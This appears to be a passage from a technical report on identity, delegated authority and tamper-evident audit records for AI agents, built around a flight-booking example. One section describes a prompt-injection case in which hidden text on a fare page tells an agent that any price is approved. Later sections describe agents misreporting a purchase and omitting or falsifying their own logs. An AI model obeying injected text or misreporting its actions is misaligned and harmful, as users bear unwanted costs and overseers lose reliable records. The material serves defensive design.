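With these tokens, the airline's server should refuse to sell the €2,140 ticket. The agency would have to ask for a new token with a higher limit, and the authorisation server could send a message describing the fare to the user's phone. An existing protocol, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, lets the agent do other work while it waits for a reply, but if the user is asleep, the fare may well expire first.

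RFC 8693 does not require the scope to shrink, so each authorisation server has to enforce that itself. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a login standard, would forbid a delegated permission from exceeding the delegator's own. It would also require services to validate the whole delegation chain, and it recommends time limits on each delegation. An agency that passed on "book flights" unchanged would satisfy the permission rule and could still buy business class, so the rule protects the user only if the original grant was narrow.

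The price limit raises a separate problem because Rich Authorization Requests, the standard that defines the `authorization_details` field, lets each service decide what the field contains. The agency and the airline would have to agree on how to write a maximum fare and whether it includes baggage and taxes. Without a shared vocabulary, nobody can reliably check that one company's scope falls within another's.

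The nested `act` entries are also weaker evidence than they appear. The user's agent has not signed its entry, so the airline must trust the authorisation server to have recorded it correctly. Under RFC 8693, a service must base access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only. United plans to restrict unauthorised agents, but an airline that followed the specification could not use a nested entry to block a particular agent. The `sub` field holds only one user, which is a problem for agents that several people share, for example in a team's chat channel. South notes that no popular protocol supports such agents.

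### Credentials bound to a key

Token exchange relies on the agency's agent proving its identity to the authorisation server. A password would bring back the original problem, so the agent usually presents a workload credential, which identifies a running piece of software. SPIFFE, a widely used framework for these credentials, gives each workload a name such as `spiffe://agency.example/booking-agent`. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks the machine and the process, then issues a short-lived signed identity document. SPIRE replaces the document automatically before it expires, so the agent never has to store a permanent secret.

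An IETF working group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is building on the same idea for software that runs across several systems. The credential contains a public key, and the workload proves that it holds the matching private key, for instance by signing each request. Access tokens can also be tied to a key. The `cnf` field in the table holds a fingerprint of the agent's key, and under a standard called DPoP the agent signs a short statement of each request's address and type. A thief who finds the token in a log file can't use it without the private key.

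Key binding does not help if the thief controls the agent's machine and can use the key there. The credential may also be less specific than an auditor would like. If an agency runs fifty copies of its agent under one name, it can tell which program made a purchase but not which copy. South would add the model, its version and its capabilities to the agent's identity, but the operator would write this description, and a signature would not prove that it is accurate.

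NIST and the OpenID Foundation broadly agree on how to proceed. NIST wants organisations to treat agents as entities in their own right, with identifiers, credentials and permissions bound to the person or system that operates them. It also wants organisations to build on existing standards. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* lists MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE among the candidates for NIST's demonstration project. Harold Booth and three co-authors continued the series on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Both posts appeared on a blog and are not binding.

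According to South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation, existing standards suit an agent that uses several tools inside one organisation while the user is present. They fall short when agents cross company boundaries, work for hours after the user has left, or delegate to further agents. The white paper urges vendors to extend open standards together, because agents would otherwise need a different identity for every platform. In its response to NIST in March 2026, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a gap between what people expect of identity systems and what companies have deployed.

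### Authenticated delegation

With token exchange, the airline relies on the authorisation server's statement that the user agreed. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the user should sign the delegation as well. Their design uses three tokens:

- an ID token, which a login provider such as Google issues to identify the user;
- an agent-ID token, which contains the agent's identifier and can also list its capabilities and limitations;
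- a delegation token, which the user signs and which refers to the other two, for example by including their hashes.

The delegation token also states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether it has been revoked. If another agent presented the token as its own, that agent's agent-ID token would not match the hash. To delegate this way, the user needs a signing key or software that holds one, which an ordinary web login does not provide.

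Information about an agent's limitations can matter as much as its identity. South and colleagues give the example of a text-only agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with a physician's credentials. The portal gives the agent a video assessment that it can't process, and the agent produces a diagnosis from the text alone. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have sent the video to a person for review.

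Users rarely write permissions in a form that software can enforce, so the paper also proposes having a model turn limits described in ordinary language into structured rules, which the user then reviews. The rules should mainly govern resources, such as databases, folders and payment accounts, because ordinary software can enforce those limits without interpreting the task. For example, a user might allow an agent to edit the folders for one project but not the financial ones, and the model would turn this into a list of folders with read and write permissions.

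The same step can take place between agents. In the flight example, the agency's agent would reply to the request with its interpretation, perhaps "one ticket, any class, up to €3,000", and the user or the user's agent would have to approve it before the agency searched for fares. This would catch a lost price limit before anyone paid, and could also leave a record of what each side understood.

South and colleagues acknowledge that users may have to sign in separately for every service, and that the login provider can see which services their agents use. Verifiable credentials, signed statements that a holder can present without going back to a central provider, would reduce this tracking, but developers would have to rebuild functions such as revocation that OAuth software already has. The translation into rules can also go wrong. A user may miss a subtle error in a long list of rules,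 and an attacker may trick the model into writing rules that allow too much. The paper leaves testing such translations to future work, which is a serious gap because the safety of the arrangement depends on the rules being right.

### Signed payment mandates

Purchases need a more exact record of consent than a general permission to book flights. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions told NIST that systems for agentic commerce should clearly distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with mandates, which are signed statements of what the user agreed to. The 2025 version has three kinds of mandate.

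| Mandate | What it records | Use in the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Cart | The exact items and price, which the user approves at the time | An economy ticket for €280 with this airline |
| Intent | Conditions for a purchase the user will not be present for | An economy ticket up to €300, refundable, by Friday |
| Payment | A notice to the card network and bank that an agent took part, and whether the user was present | An agent is buying a ticket with the user's card |

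For a cart mandate, the merchant signs the offer, the user's device shows it, and the user approves it with a key on the device. If the economy fare then expires and the agent picks a business-class ticket, the new cart does not match the one the user signed. Any company that checks the mandate can refuse the payment, and the user has good evidence in a dispute. Mastercard's system made a similar check in the Travelport trial.

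An intent mandate offers weaker protection because the agent chooses the purchase after the user signs. It works well for conditions that software can check against an offer, such as a price limit or a deadline, but badly if the user signs only the words "a cheap flight". The signature proves only that someone approved the text on the user's device, and people often approve things without reading them.

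The FIDO Alliance, which is standardising AP2, is also looking at credentials that would bind an agent to a particular user, but NIST said in August that this work was in its early phases. Mandates don't cover most of what agents do, such as changing files or answering customers.

### Chains that cross companies

The tokens in the table came from a single authorisation server that both the agency and the airline trusted. In practice each company would probably have its own. A newer specification, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, lets one company's server accept a signed statement from another's and issue its own token. The airline still has to decide beforehand whose statements to accept. SPIFFE has a similar limit, because its credentials come from whoever controls the machines, and the airline can't inspect the agency's machines.

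Older systems may lose the link between an action and whoever authorised it, even when the companies trust one another. South suggests placing a gateway in front of services that were not built to handle agents, to swap a detailed agent token for the simple API key the old service accepts. This makes adoption easier, but the old service's log will then show only the key. If the airline used such a gateway, the gateway's log might be the only record linking the user, the agency and the purchase.

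Proponents offer two main replies. Companies could join a federation and accept identities that a common authority vouches for, instead of making a separate agreement with every partner. Or each agent could have a portable identifier and manage its own keys. A portable identifier can show that the same key holder has returned, but someone else still has to confirm which company is behind it. Neither approach would expose an agency that secretly lets a subcontractor's agent use its key, since the airline would see only the agency. *AI Identity* reports that both NIST's project and industry guidance treat the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to adoption by companies.

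### A misled agent with valid authority

Agents read web pages, emails and messages from other agents, and an attacker can hide instructions in any of these. Suppose the agency's agent reads a fare page with hidden text saying that the user has approved any price. The agent buys the business-class ticket with its own key and a valid token. The airline checks the signatures, the expiry time and the delegation chain, and finds nothing wrong. The identity system has correctly identified the agent and the user, but it does not show that the attacker caused the purchase.

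South and colleagues reply that resource permissions still limit the damage, because ordinary software enforces them even if an attack has completely fooled the model. A €300 limit in the token would stop the €2,140 purchase, but it would not stop the attacker from steering the agent to a bad €290 ticket from a preferred seller. The protection also works only if the limits were set before the agent read the hostile text and no model can loosen them afterwards.

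Asking the user to confirm each risky step is another defence, but it soon becomes less effective as users tire of the requests. Fisher and Galluzzo compare it with attacks that flood people with login prompts until they approve one to make the prompts stop. South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as the number of agents grows. Fisher and Galluzzo mention an alternative in which the user approves a plan for the whole task and the agent needs further approval only to depart from it. The software that detects departures must then work even when the agent has been manipulated.

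### A permitted purchase that the user did not want

An agent can buy the wrong ticket even when authorisation works at every hop, as would happen if the user had set the €3,000 limit mentioned earlier. On an older booking site, the user clicked on a particular flight, and that click was fairly clear evidence of intent. An agent has to infer intent from a sentence, an email or a voice message, and a token records only the resulting permission.

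Readers made a related objection in the comments under NIST's August post. One wrote that after an agent receives permission, it can change tools, delegate or find another route to its goal, so the task can drift from what the user meant even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. Another wrote that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Several commenters were promoting their own products, but the objection is right.

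Proponents can answer that narrower permissions and exact mandates bring the authorisation closer to what the user intended. This works quite well for a purchase, because a person can review one price and one set of ticket conditions. It works less well for tasks like tidying up a company's customer database, where nobody can list the acceptable changes in advance. There, the best available evidence of what the user wanted may be the original request and the agent's replies, which access tokens don't contain.

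Tokens also expire quickly. The airline's token in the example lasts five minutes, but the user may complain months later. An auditor can use the chain of delegation only if one of the companies has kept the token's contents with a record of the purchase.

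## What should a record of an agent's behaviour contain?

Companies already log payments. For the business-class ticket, the booking agency's log might contain this line:

```
2026-05-28T10:04:12Z  payment executed  amount=2140.00 EUR  status=ok
```

The line shows that money moved and when. It doesn't identify the agent that requested the payment or the user it acted for, or link to any request, permission or approval. An auditor could look for other events at about the same time, but a busy agency may handle many bookings in the same second. Kühlewind and Birkholz consider this typical of traditional logs. They note that financial rules such as the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the EU's payment services directive require transactions to be attributable and authorised as well as auditable.

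A longer line would not solve the problem, because the agency never received the user's original words and the airline never received the message that the user's agent sent to the agency. The evidence therefore has to come from several companies and be joined together.

### Four record types and a shared context

In Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, each participant records its own part of the task. There are four types of record:

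- An interaction record covers what passes between a user and an agent, such as prompts, approvals and refusals. It also covers conversations between agents.
- An action record covers a tool call.
- A delegation record covers a hand-over of authority, including who gave it, who received it, its scope and any limits.
- An authorisation transition record covers a change in what an agent may do, with the old permissions, the new ones, the cause and whoever was responsible.

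The last type exists because an agent's permissions can change during a task, as users approve extra steps and tokens expire. If $A(t)$ is the set of permissions after the latest transition up to time $t$, an action at time $t$ that needs the permissions $P$ was authorised only if

$$P \subseteq A(t)$$

The draft's sample records show how useful this check is. In them, "agent-42" creates a calendar entry at 10:00, and the action record lists permission to write to the calendar. But according to the transition record, the user granted that permission at 10:02, and the agent could only read the calendar before then. At 10:01 the agent also gives a second agent permission to send email, though no sample shows that it had this permission itself. The samples only illustrate the layout, so this is probably an oversight. In a real log, these records would suggest two violations, and the first would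 not be visible from the action record alone.

A shared audit context links the records. It is a small set of identifiers sent with each request, either in the headers of a web request or inside an access token. The trace identifier stays the same for the whole task, and the parent identifier points to the event that led to the current one. The context also identifies the acting agent and the party it acts for, and includes the delegation chain so far and a reference to the current permissions. No central system matches the records, so if one company drops the identifiers, the auditor loses the link to everything that follows.

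The delegation chain can appear twice, as nested `act` entries in the token and as a plain list in the audit record. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave the method for reconciling the two to a future specification. Until then, an auditor should compare them if the company has kept the token's contents, because whoever writes the record could get the plain list wrong.

### The flight in seven records

Suppose the tokens in the flight example permitted "book flights" without a price limit, so the airline had no reason to refuse an expensive ticket. The user had told their agent to ask before buying anything above €300. The companies might then hold the following records, all with the trace identifier `trace-flight`.

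| Record | Parent | Time | Recorded by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `int-1` | None | 10:00:00 | User's agent | The user asks for a cheap economy flight and wants to approve any fare above €300 |
| `auth-1` | `int-1` | 10:00:20 | Authorisation server | The user's agent gains permission to book flights |
| `del-1` | `auth-1` | 10:01:00 | User's agent | The user's agent asks the agency's agent for one economy ticket and passes on the €300 rule |
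| `int-2` | `del-1` | 10:01:01 | Agency | The agency receives a request for one economy ticket, with the €300 rule |
| `act-1` | `int-2` | 10:04:00 | Airline | The agency's agent tries to buy an economy ticket for €280; the airline refuses because the fare has expired |
| `del-2` | `act-1` | 10:04:10 | Agency | The agency's agent asks the airline's agent for the next available ticket, with no price rule |
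| `act-2` | `del-2` | 10:04:12 | Airline | The airline's agent issues a non-cancellable business-class ticket for €2,140 |

The auditor starts with the ticket and follows the parent identifiers back. The request in `int-2` contains a price rule but the order in `del-2` does not, so the rule was lost inside the agency after the cheap fare expired. The auditor then looks for a record of the user approving the higher fare or withdrawing the rule, and finds none.

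The agency's own record of the request, `int-2`, matters most here because `del-1` shows only what the user's agent says it sent. If the agency had received a message without the rule, the user's agent or its connection to the agency would have been at fault. Kühlewind and Birkholz want hand-overs between companies recorded in enough detail for an auditor on either side to understand them without access to the other side's systems.

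Parent identifiers also show the right sequence of events when clocks are inaccurate. `del-2` and `act-2` are two seconds apart, so if the airline's clock ran three seconds slow, the timestamps would put the ticket before the order. The identifiers help less with permissions, because a user's approval and an agent's purchase may not be linked, and the auditor then has to rely on the timestamps.

In the draft's layout, the last record might look like this:

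```json
{
  "event_id": "act-2",
  "trace_id": "trace-flight",
  "parent_id": "del-2",
  "timestamp": "2026-05-28T10:04:12Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "airline-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "user-7" },
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "ticketing.airline.example",
    "operation": "issue_ticket"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["user-7", "user-agent", "agency-agent", "airline-agent"],
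  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["flights.book"],
    "expires_at": "2026-05-28T10:09:10Z"
  },
  "result": {
    "status": "issued",
    "class": "business",
    "price_eur": 2140,
    "cancellable": false
  }
}
```

The `result` field is an addition to the draft's sample action record, which identifies the service and the operation but has no field for the inputs or the outcome. Without `result`, `act-2` would show that the agent issued a ticket but not the ticket's price or class, and the auditor would see nothing wrong. Kühlewind and Birkholz prefer to store a hash of a tool's output instead of the output itself, partly for privacy. The auditor would then also need the original output.

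### The verifiable agent conversation format

The seven records show that the error occurred inside the agency, but not what its agent was doing at the time. To find that out, the auditor needs a record of the agent's session. Kühlewind and Birkholz's main candidate for recording conversations between users and agents is the format that Birkholz and colleagues propose. The format's second version, dated 31 August 2026, removes the earlier contradiction by using milliseconds for all numeric times, but it keeps the record structure and the faulty legal citations.

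Each record contains a version number, an identifier and one session. The session has its own identifier, the model and its provider, and an ordered list of entries. There are five types of entry:

- A message contains an instruction to the agent or the agent's reply.
- A tool call contains the tool's name and the inputs.
- A tool result contains the output and can include an error flag. A shared call identifier can link it to its tool call.
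- A reasoning entry contains text that the model produced while working, where the developer makes it available. This text may be encrypted.
- A system event marks something outside the conversation, such as the start of the session or a change of permissions.

In the agency's session, the auditor might find a message with the €300 rule, a tool call for the €280 fare and a result with the error "fare expired". A reasoning entry might then read "fare gone, take the next one", followed by a tool call without a price limit. These entries would narrow the failure to a single step, although the written reasoning may not reflect what caused the purchase.

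The format is weaker at identifying who was speaking. A message labelled "user" may come from a person or another agent, so if the agency's session contains a "user" message that reads "go ahead", the label doesn't show whether a person approved anything. The format also has a contributor label, but it applies only to lines of code, and Birkholz and colleagues have not yet validated that part of the format against real sessions.

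The `recording-agent` field identifies the software that made the record. Birkholz and colleagues keep it separate from the agent's identity because an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. However, the field is optional and requires only a name. In McCarthy-Howe's example for the vCon version, the agent is a Claude model and the recorder is Claude Code, the software that runs it. The recorder is separate from the model, but the same operator may control both.

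### A test on five coding agents

In an earlier working copy of *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, Birkholz and Heldt (2026) drew on 1,452 sessions from five coding agents to test the format: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor. They checked 13 combinations of agent and model against the format. They also counted how many of the five agents supply each field.

| Field | Agents that supply it |
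|---|---|
| Type of entry | 5 of 5 |
| Tool name and inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Time | 4 of 5 |
| Session identifier | 4 of 5 |
| Model name | 4 of 5 |
| Tool output | 4 of 5 |
| Entry identifier | 3 of 5 |
| Link between a tool call and its result | 3 of 5 |
| Link to the parent message | 2 of 5 |

Cursor's logs had no times, identifiers or model names, so the conversion software generated a session identifier and entered the model as "unknown". Birkholz and Heldt acknowledge that required fields either exist in all five agents or "are fabricated by the converter". This is reasonable for software compatibility but risky for evidence, because the format has no standard way to mark an identifier that the converter added later.

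Because of these gaps, the format makes times, entry identifiers and call identifiers optional. A record can therefore pass the format's checks without showing when anything happened or which result belongs to which tool call. The test showed that the format can hold what existing coding agents log, but it did not measure whether those logs were complete. It also did not cover agents that make payments or work across several companies.

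### What developers record now

At the IETF's March meeting, Birkholz and colleagues described agent logs as proprietary and specific to each vendor. The main attempt at a common vocabulary comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software. Its basic unit, the span, records one operation with its start and end. The spans from one task form a trace.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define names for operations such as creating an agent, invoking it and executing a tool. A span, which is the record of one operation, can include the agent's identifier and version, the conversation identifier, the model, the type of error and the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes). Developers already use these names. For example, Claude Code can supply the conversation identifier, the model and the tool name,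 according to the monitoring company Honeycomb.

When an agent is invoked, the conventions always require a record of only the type of operation and the model's provider. The recorded provider is the software's best guess, since a request may pass through an intermediary to a different company's model. Developers have to opt in to record the text of messages. An auditor may therefore learn that the agency's agent ran for four minutes and used 9,000 tokens, but not that anyone gave it a €300 rule. The agent conventions also have no fields for delegated authority or approvals.

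The vocabulary is still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the provider field. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, says the conventions are still in development. An auditor who compares logs from different years may therefore find the same information under different names.

Sampling is a bigger problem for audits. Companies often keep only some traces, which works well for finding recurring faults. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* notes that Dapper, the Google system behind much of modern tracing, kept one trace in 1,024. At that rate, the log has about a 0.1% chance of including the disputed booking. Operators can switch sampling off, but then they have to pay to store every trace.

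Tracing across companies usually relies on W3C Trace Context, a web standard for passing identifiers from one service to the next. Its main header contains a version number, a trace identifier, a parent identifier and a flag that shows whether the caller may have recorded the trace. These identifiers could link the three companies' logs, but the standard also lets a service start a new trace when a request arrives from outside. Kühlewind and Birkholz see Trace Context as a possible basis for their audit context, but they would have to add identity, delegation and the state of permissions.

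McCarthy-Howe's proposal stores the agent's session in a vCon file, the format for recorded conversations. The agent and the user are both parties to the conversation, and their visible messages are stored as ordinary dialogue. The full session record goes in the analysis section, and changed files or other products of the agent's work are stored as attachments. This gives the user a clear place in the record, and companies can use vCon's existing tools to record consent and remove sensitive parts. The proposal adds no field for delegated authority.

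Software that doesn't support the extension can ignore the agent's session and show only the visible conversation. McCarthy-Howe therefore recommends marking the extension as critical when readers must process the session, for example because it contains the only record of a tool call that authorised something. The two drafts also still use different names for the main field, which is `session-trace` in McCarthy-Howe's sample and `session` in the conversation format.

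| Field | Audit architecture | Conversation format | OpenTelemetry for agents | Trace Context | vCon agent session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task or session identifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the embedded record |
| Link to an earlier event | Yes | Optional | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Time | Yes | Optional | Yes | No | Yes |
| Acting agent | Yes | Model and provider | If available | No | Yes, as a party |
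| User behind the action | Yes | Only a "user" label | No | No | Yes, as a party |
| Delegation chain | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Permissions in force | Yes | Only as an event | No | No | Only as an event |
| Approvals | Yes | As messages or events | No | No | As dialogue or events |
| Tool inputs and results | Not in the sample | Yes | Opt-in | No | In the embedded record |
| Model's reasoning | If available | If available | Token counts; text is opt-in | No | If available |
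| Identity of the recorder | Planned | Optional | Name of the logging library | No | Recommended |

Only the audit architecture covers delegation and permissions, but it is also the least finished, since its "yes" entries rest on sample records with placeholder names. It needs a session format to supply the detail. The companies could combine the two by adding the trace identifier to each session record, since the conversation format accepts extra fields.

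### Retries, blocked attempts, fallbacks and approvals

Auditors often need records of an agent's failed attempts. Developers mostly keep logs to find faults and control costs, so they may see little reason to keep those records once a later attempt succeeds.

Suppose the airline issues a ticket but its reply gets lost, so the agency's software times out and sends the order again. If a networking library beneath the agent resends the order, the agent's log shows one purchase and the airline's log shows two. A good record would give each attempt its own identifier and both attempts a shared identifier for the intended purchase. The conversation format can link a tool call to its result, but it has no field that links a second attempt to the first.

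A record should include blocked attempts because they can change the meaning of a successful one. Suppose the agency's agent tries fares of €2,600 and €2,300, a payment control with a €2,200 limit blocks both, and the agent then buys the ticket for €2,140. A log of completed payments would show only a purchase within the limit, not that the agent had tried lower and lower fares until the control allowed one. The airline might never receive the blocked requests, so the payment control has to record them.

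A fallback is a substitute that software uses when its first choice fails. In the flight example, the business-class ticket was a fallback for an expired economy fare, and only `act-1` shows why the agent ordered again. An operator's software may also switch to another model when the usual one is unavailable. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the requested model and the model that responded, which can show that the model changed but not why.

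The record should contain each request for approval as well as the user's answer. If the agency logs each request when its agent makes it, an auditor can tell whether the user never replied or the agent never asked. The record should also include the exact text the user saw, because a user who approves "the next available flight" has not approved a €2,140 ticket.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also want to record cases in which an agent should have asked a person and didn't. This is difficult because an agent that has lost the €300 rule can't detect when it should ask. Separate software that still has the rule would have to detect the omission, or an auditor would have to find it afterwards.

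### The airline's record and the agent's report

After the purchase, the agency's agent might tell the user that it has booked an economy ticket for €280, because that was the last fare it had discussed. The software around the model would have a more reliable record of the order it sent, but only the airline's record shows what order the airline received and which ticket it issued. Misleading the agency's agent would let an attacker falsify the agent's report but not the airline's log.

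This is why Kühlewind and Birkholz want tools and services to record each request as they received it, rather than as the agent reported it. But their draft is inconsistent about who should write the action records. One passage has agents write them and services write separate "service records", which are not among the four types. Another defines an action record as one made where the action took effect, which for a ticket sale would be at the airline. A final specification needs to settle this, because a log that the agency's agent writes about its own purchase is much weaker evidence than the airline's log.

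The airline's record is limited too, because the airline never received the user's instructions and may prefer a version of events in which it owes no refund. The auditor therefore needs both companies' records, and can usefully start with any differences between them.

Often no second company is involved. For example, a coding agent that edits files or runs commands on its operator's own machine may not contact any outside service. The operating system can keep a log that the agent has no permission to change. This protects the log from a misled agent, but not from an operator that wants to hide something.

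## How can a record be made hard to falsify?

Suppose the user in the flight example complains in June, a few weeks after the purchase. The booking agency controls its own log, and if it wants to avoid a refund, it could corrupt that log in several ways:

- Editing: the agency deletes the €300 rule from the request it received.
- Deletion: it removes the order in which its agent left the rule out.
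- Reordering: it takes an approval that the user gave for a later hotel booking and puts it before the flight purchase.
- Cutting off the end: it drops everything after the economy fare expired, as if its logging had crashed.
- Backdating: it writes a new approval in June and dates it 28 May.
- Showing different versions: it gives the user a log that blames the airline, and the airline a log that blames the user.
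- Never recording: its software didn't log the order in the first place.

Cryptography can expose the first six if someone outside the agency holds the right evidence, but it can't expose the last one by itself.

### A chain of three records

In a hash chain with the hash function $H$ and a fixed starting value $h_0$, the hash of record $i$ is

$$h_i = H(\text{record}_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

The agency's log for the flight might contain the three records below. The hashes are invented and shortened. A real hash from SHA-256, the usual function, has 64 characters.

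| $i$ | Record | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request for one economy ticket; ask the user above €300 | `start` | `7d2a` |
| 2 | Airline refuses the €280 fare because it has expired | `7d2a` | `91c4` |
| 3 | Order for the next available ticket, with no price rule | `91c4` | `e05b` |

If the agency deletes the €300 rule from record 1, that record's hash changes, but record 2 still contains the old hash, `7d2a`. If it removes record 2, record 3 refers to a hash that no remaining record has. Swapping two records also breaks the links.

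The agency can remove record 3 without breaking the chain, because the first two records form a valid chain on their own. It can also edit record 1 and recompute the later hashes. Both changes can be detected if someone else already has the latest hash. If the agency had sent `e05b` to the airline with its order, any log it produced in June would have to give the same value after the third record.

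### Signatures and the four integrity levels

An intruder or a misled agent may be able to edit the log without access to the signing key. If every record is signed, that attacker can't rebuild the chain but can still delete records from the end. The agency has the key, so it can rewrite and re-sign the whole log.

Signatures make it riskier for the agency to show different people different versions of the chain. If the user and the airline compare their copies and find that their third records differ but both carry the agency's valid signature, they can prove that the agency signed both. With an unsigned chain, the agency could claim that someone had forged one of them.

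Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a record on four levels:

- Level 0: nothing reveals a change.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography links them.
- Level 2: hashes link the entries.
- Level 3: entries or batches of entries have digital signatures, so third parties can verify them without relying on the original system.

Their example of level 3 is Aegis, a firewall for tool calls that some of the same researchers built. It signs its records and links them with hashes. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call, including the time to check the call against policies. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the delay is a weak argument against signing.

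An operator's own signature probably doesn't deserve the top level. The agency could rewrite its log in June, sign every entry with its own key and still reach level 3. An outsider could verify the signatures without the agency's help, but would still have to trust the agency about the contents of the records. The definition also doesn't require signed entries to be linked. If they aren't, the agency can remove one without leaving a trace, which makes a level 2 log stronger on that point.

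The scale would be more useful if it also covered who holds the signing key and whether anyone outside the company has a copy of the latest hash. A level 2 log whose latest hash is sent to the airline every minute is better evidence against the agency than a level 3 log kept only inside the agency.

### Merkle trees

To check one record in a hash chain against the latest hash, an auditor has to recompute every link after it. In a log of a million bookings, that means processing half a million records on average, and a user who ran the same check would see other customers' trips.

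A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. For four records with hashes $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$,

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(a,b),\ H(c,d)\big)$$

To prove that the third record is in the log, the agency gives the user the record along with $d$ and $H(a,b)$. The user computes $c$ from the record, combines it with $d$, combines the result with $H(a,b)$, and checks that the final hash equals the root. The two hashes supplied by the agency are an inclusion proof. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so proving that a record is in a log of $n$ records takes at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ hashes. For a million records that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

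A similar short proof, called a consistency proof, shows that an older version of the log is the beginning of the current one. Someone who saved the root on 28 May can ask for a consistency proof in June. If the agency has since changed, removed or inserted anything under the old root, it can't provide one.

Crosby and Wallach's 2009 paper, *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, says that the keeper of a log must be able to prove that individual events are still there and that the log agrees with its earlier states. Their design, a version of the Merkle tree, handled more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 checks a second on the hardware of the time. It relies on outside auditors to ask for the proofs. If nobody outside has saved a root, the hash that summarizes the whole tree, the keeper can build a new tree undetected.

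### Transparency logs and receipts

A transparency log gives the job of keeping the roots to a separate service. The IETF published a standard architecture for such services in June 2026, under the name SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). It is a Proposed Standard with the IETF's consensus behind it, so it has much more authority than the drafts on agent records. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, wrote it mainly for statements about software, such as lists of components or test results, but the service doesn't need to understand what it registers. For the agency's order, registration would work as follows:

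1. The agency signs the record and sends it to the service. It can send a hash instead if the record is confidential.
2. The service verifies the signature and checks that the required fields are present.
3. It applies its registration policy, which is itself an entry in the log.
4. It adds the record to the log.
5. It returns a receipt, which is an inclusion proof with the service's own signature.

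Anyone who has the service's public key can check the receipt offline. The standard's sample receipt, for the last record in a log of eight, contains three hashes, as the formula predicts.

Receipts make backdating much harder because the registration time comes from the service. An approval that the agency invents in June can't get a receipt from May. But a receipt only proves that the record existed by the time it was registered, so the agency can still change a record before submitting it. Kühlewind and Birkholz want important records registered before they leave the operator's environment "or as soon as network conditions permit". An operator could easily abuse that exception, so an auditor should be suspicious of long gaps between a record's own time and its receipt.

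The service could also show different logs to different people. The standard forbids this, but users can detect it only if they compare the roots they received. Kühlewind and Birkholz advise anyone who needs protection from a compromised service to register records with several services and check that they agree.

The table shows what each method exposes when the agency itself is the suspect.

| Corruption | Hash chain | Signed chain | Merkle tree with a root saved outside | Transparency log |
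|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing, deletion or reordering | Only if the agency doesn't recompute the chain | Only if the agency doesn't re-sign the chain | Yes, for records under that root | Yes, after registration |
| Cutting off the end | No | No | Yes, for records under that root | Yes, after registration |
| Backdating | No | No | Yes, to before that root | Yes, except for the delay before registration |
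| Different versions | If people compare copies, but without proof of who changed one | If people compare copies | If people compare roots | If people compare roots |
| Never recording | No | No | No | No |

### The Right to History kernel

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their own computers. Zhang built PunkGo, an open-source program, to provide this record. An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks that the agent has permission to act on the target, counts the action against a budget, adds an event to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. Users can also make PunkGo hold certain actions until a person approves them.

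Zhang tested the log by changing a stored event directly in the database. The event's hash no longer matched the tree, and its inclusion proof failed. A separate verifier confirmed ten out of ten proofs from an unaltered log. The paper's formal arguments that the log is append-only and complete are sketches and have not been machine-checked.

On a desktop PC, PunkGo took a median of 0.7 milliseconds to record an observation and about 1.3 milliseconds for an action that changed something. It handled roughly 400 actions a second. At 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof contained 14 hashes and took up 448 bytes.

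These speeds come from logs that started empty. PunkGo loads all of the tree's hashes each time it adds a record, so it slows down as the log grows. Zhang found a test with 100,000 entries impractical, and a user whose agents took a thousand actions a day would reach that size in 100 days. The problem is in the implementation, and Zhang proposes to fix it by loading only the needed hashes.

A more serious limit of the design is that PunkGo doesn't log attempts it rejects, so its log wouldn't show that an agent had tried lower and lower fares until a payment control allowed one. Zhang argues that every attempt uses up some of the agent's budget, which discourages probing. But according to the paper, PunkGo rejects a forbidden action in its first step, before it deducts anything from the budget. A rejected action uses up budget only if a person refused it or didn't answer within a time limit,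 and then it uses 20% of the reserved amount.

PunkGo also doesn't protect the log from anyone with full control of the computer, who could stop the program, edit the database and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer, that person is usually the user, so the log can help the user find out what an agent did but would do little to convince an airline in a dispute over a refund. Regularly publishing the root somewhere else would help. PunkGo can export signed roots for this purpose, but Zhang has not built the service to publish them.

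Agents run commands themselves and report the results to PunkGo, which checks only the report's format. An agent could report a false result, or act without reporting anything. The paper's completeness guarantee covers only permitted actions that agents submit and have the budget for, which is much less than "every AI agent action".

### An audit trail for the life of a model

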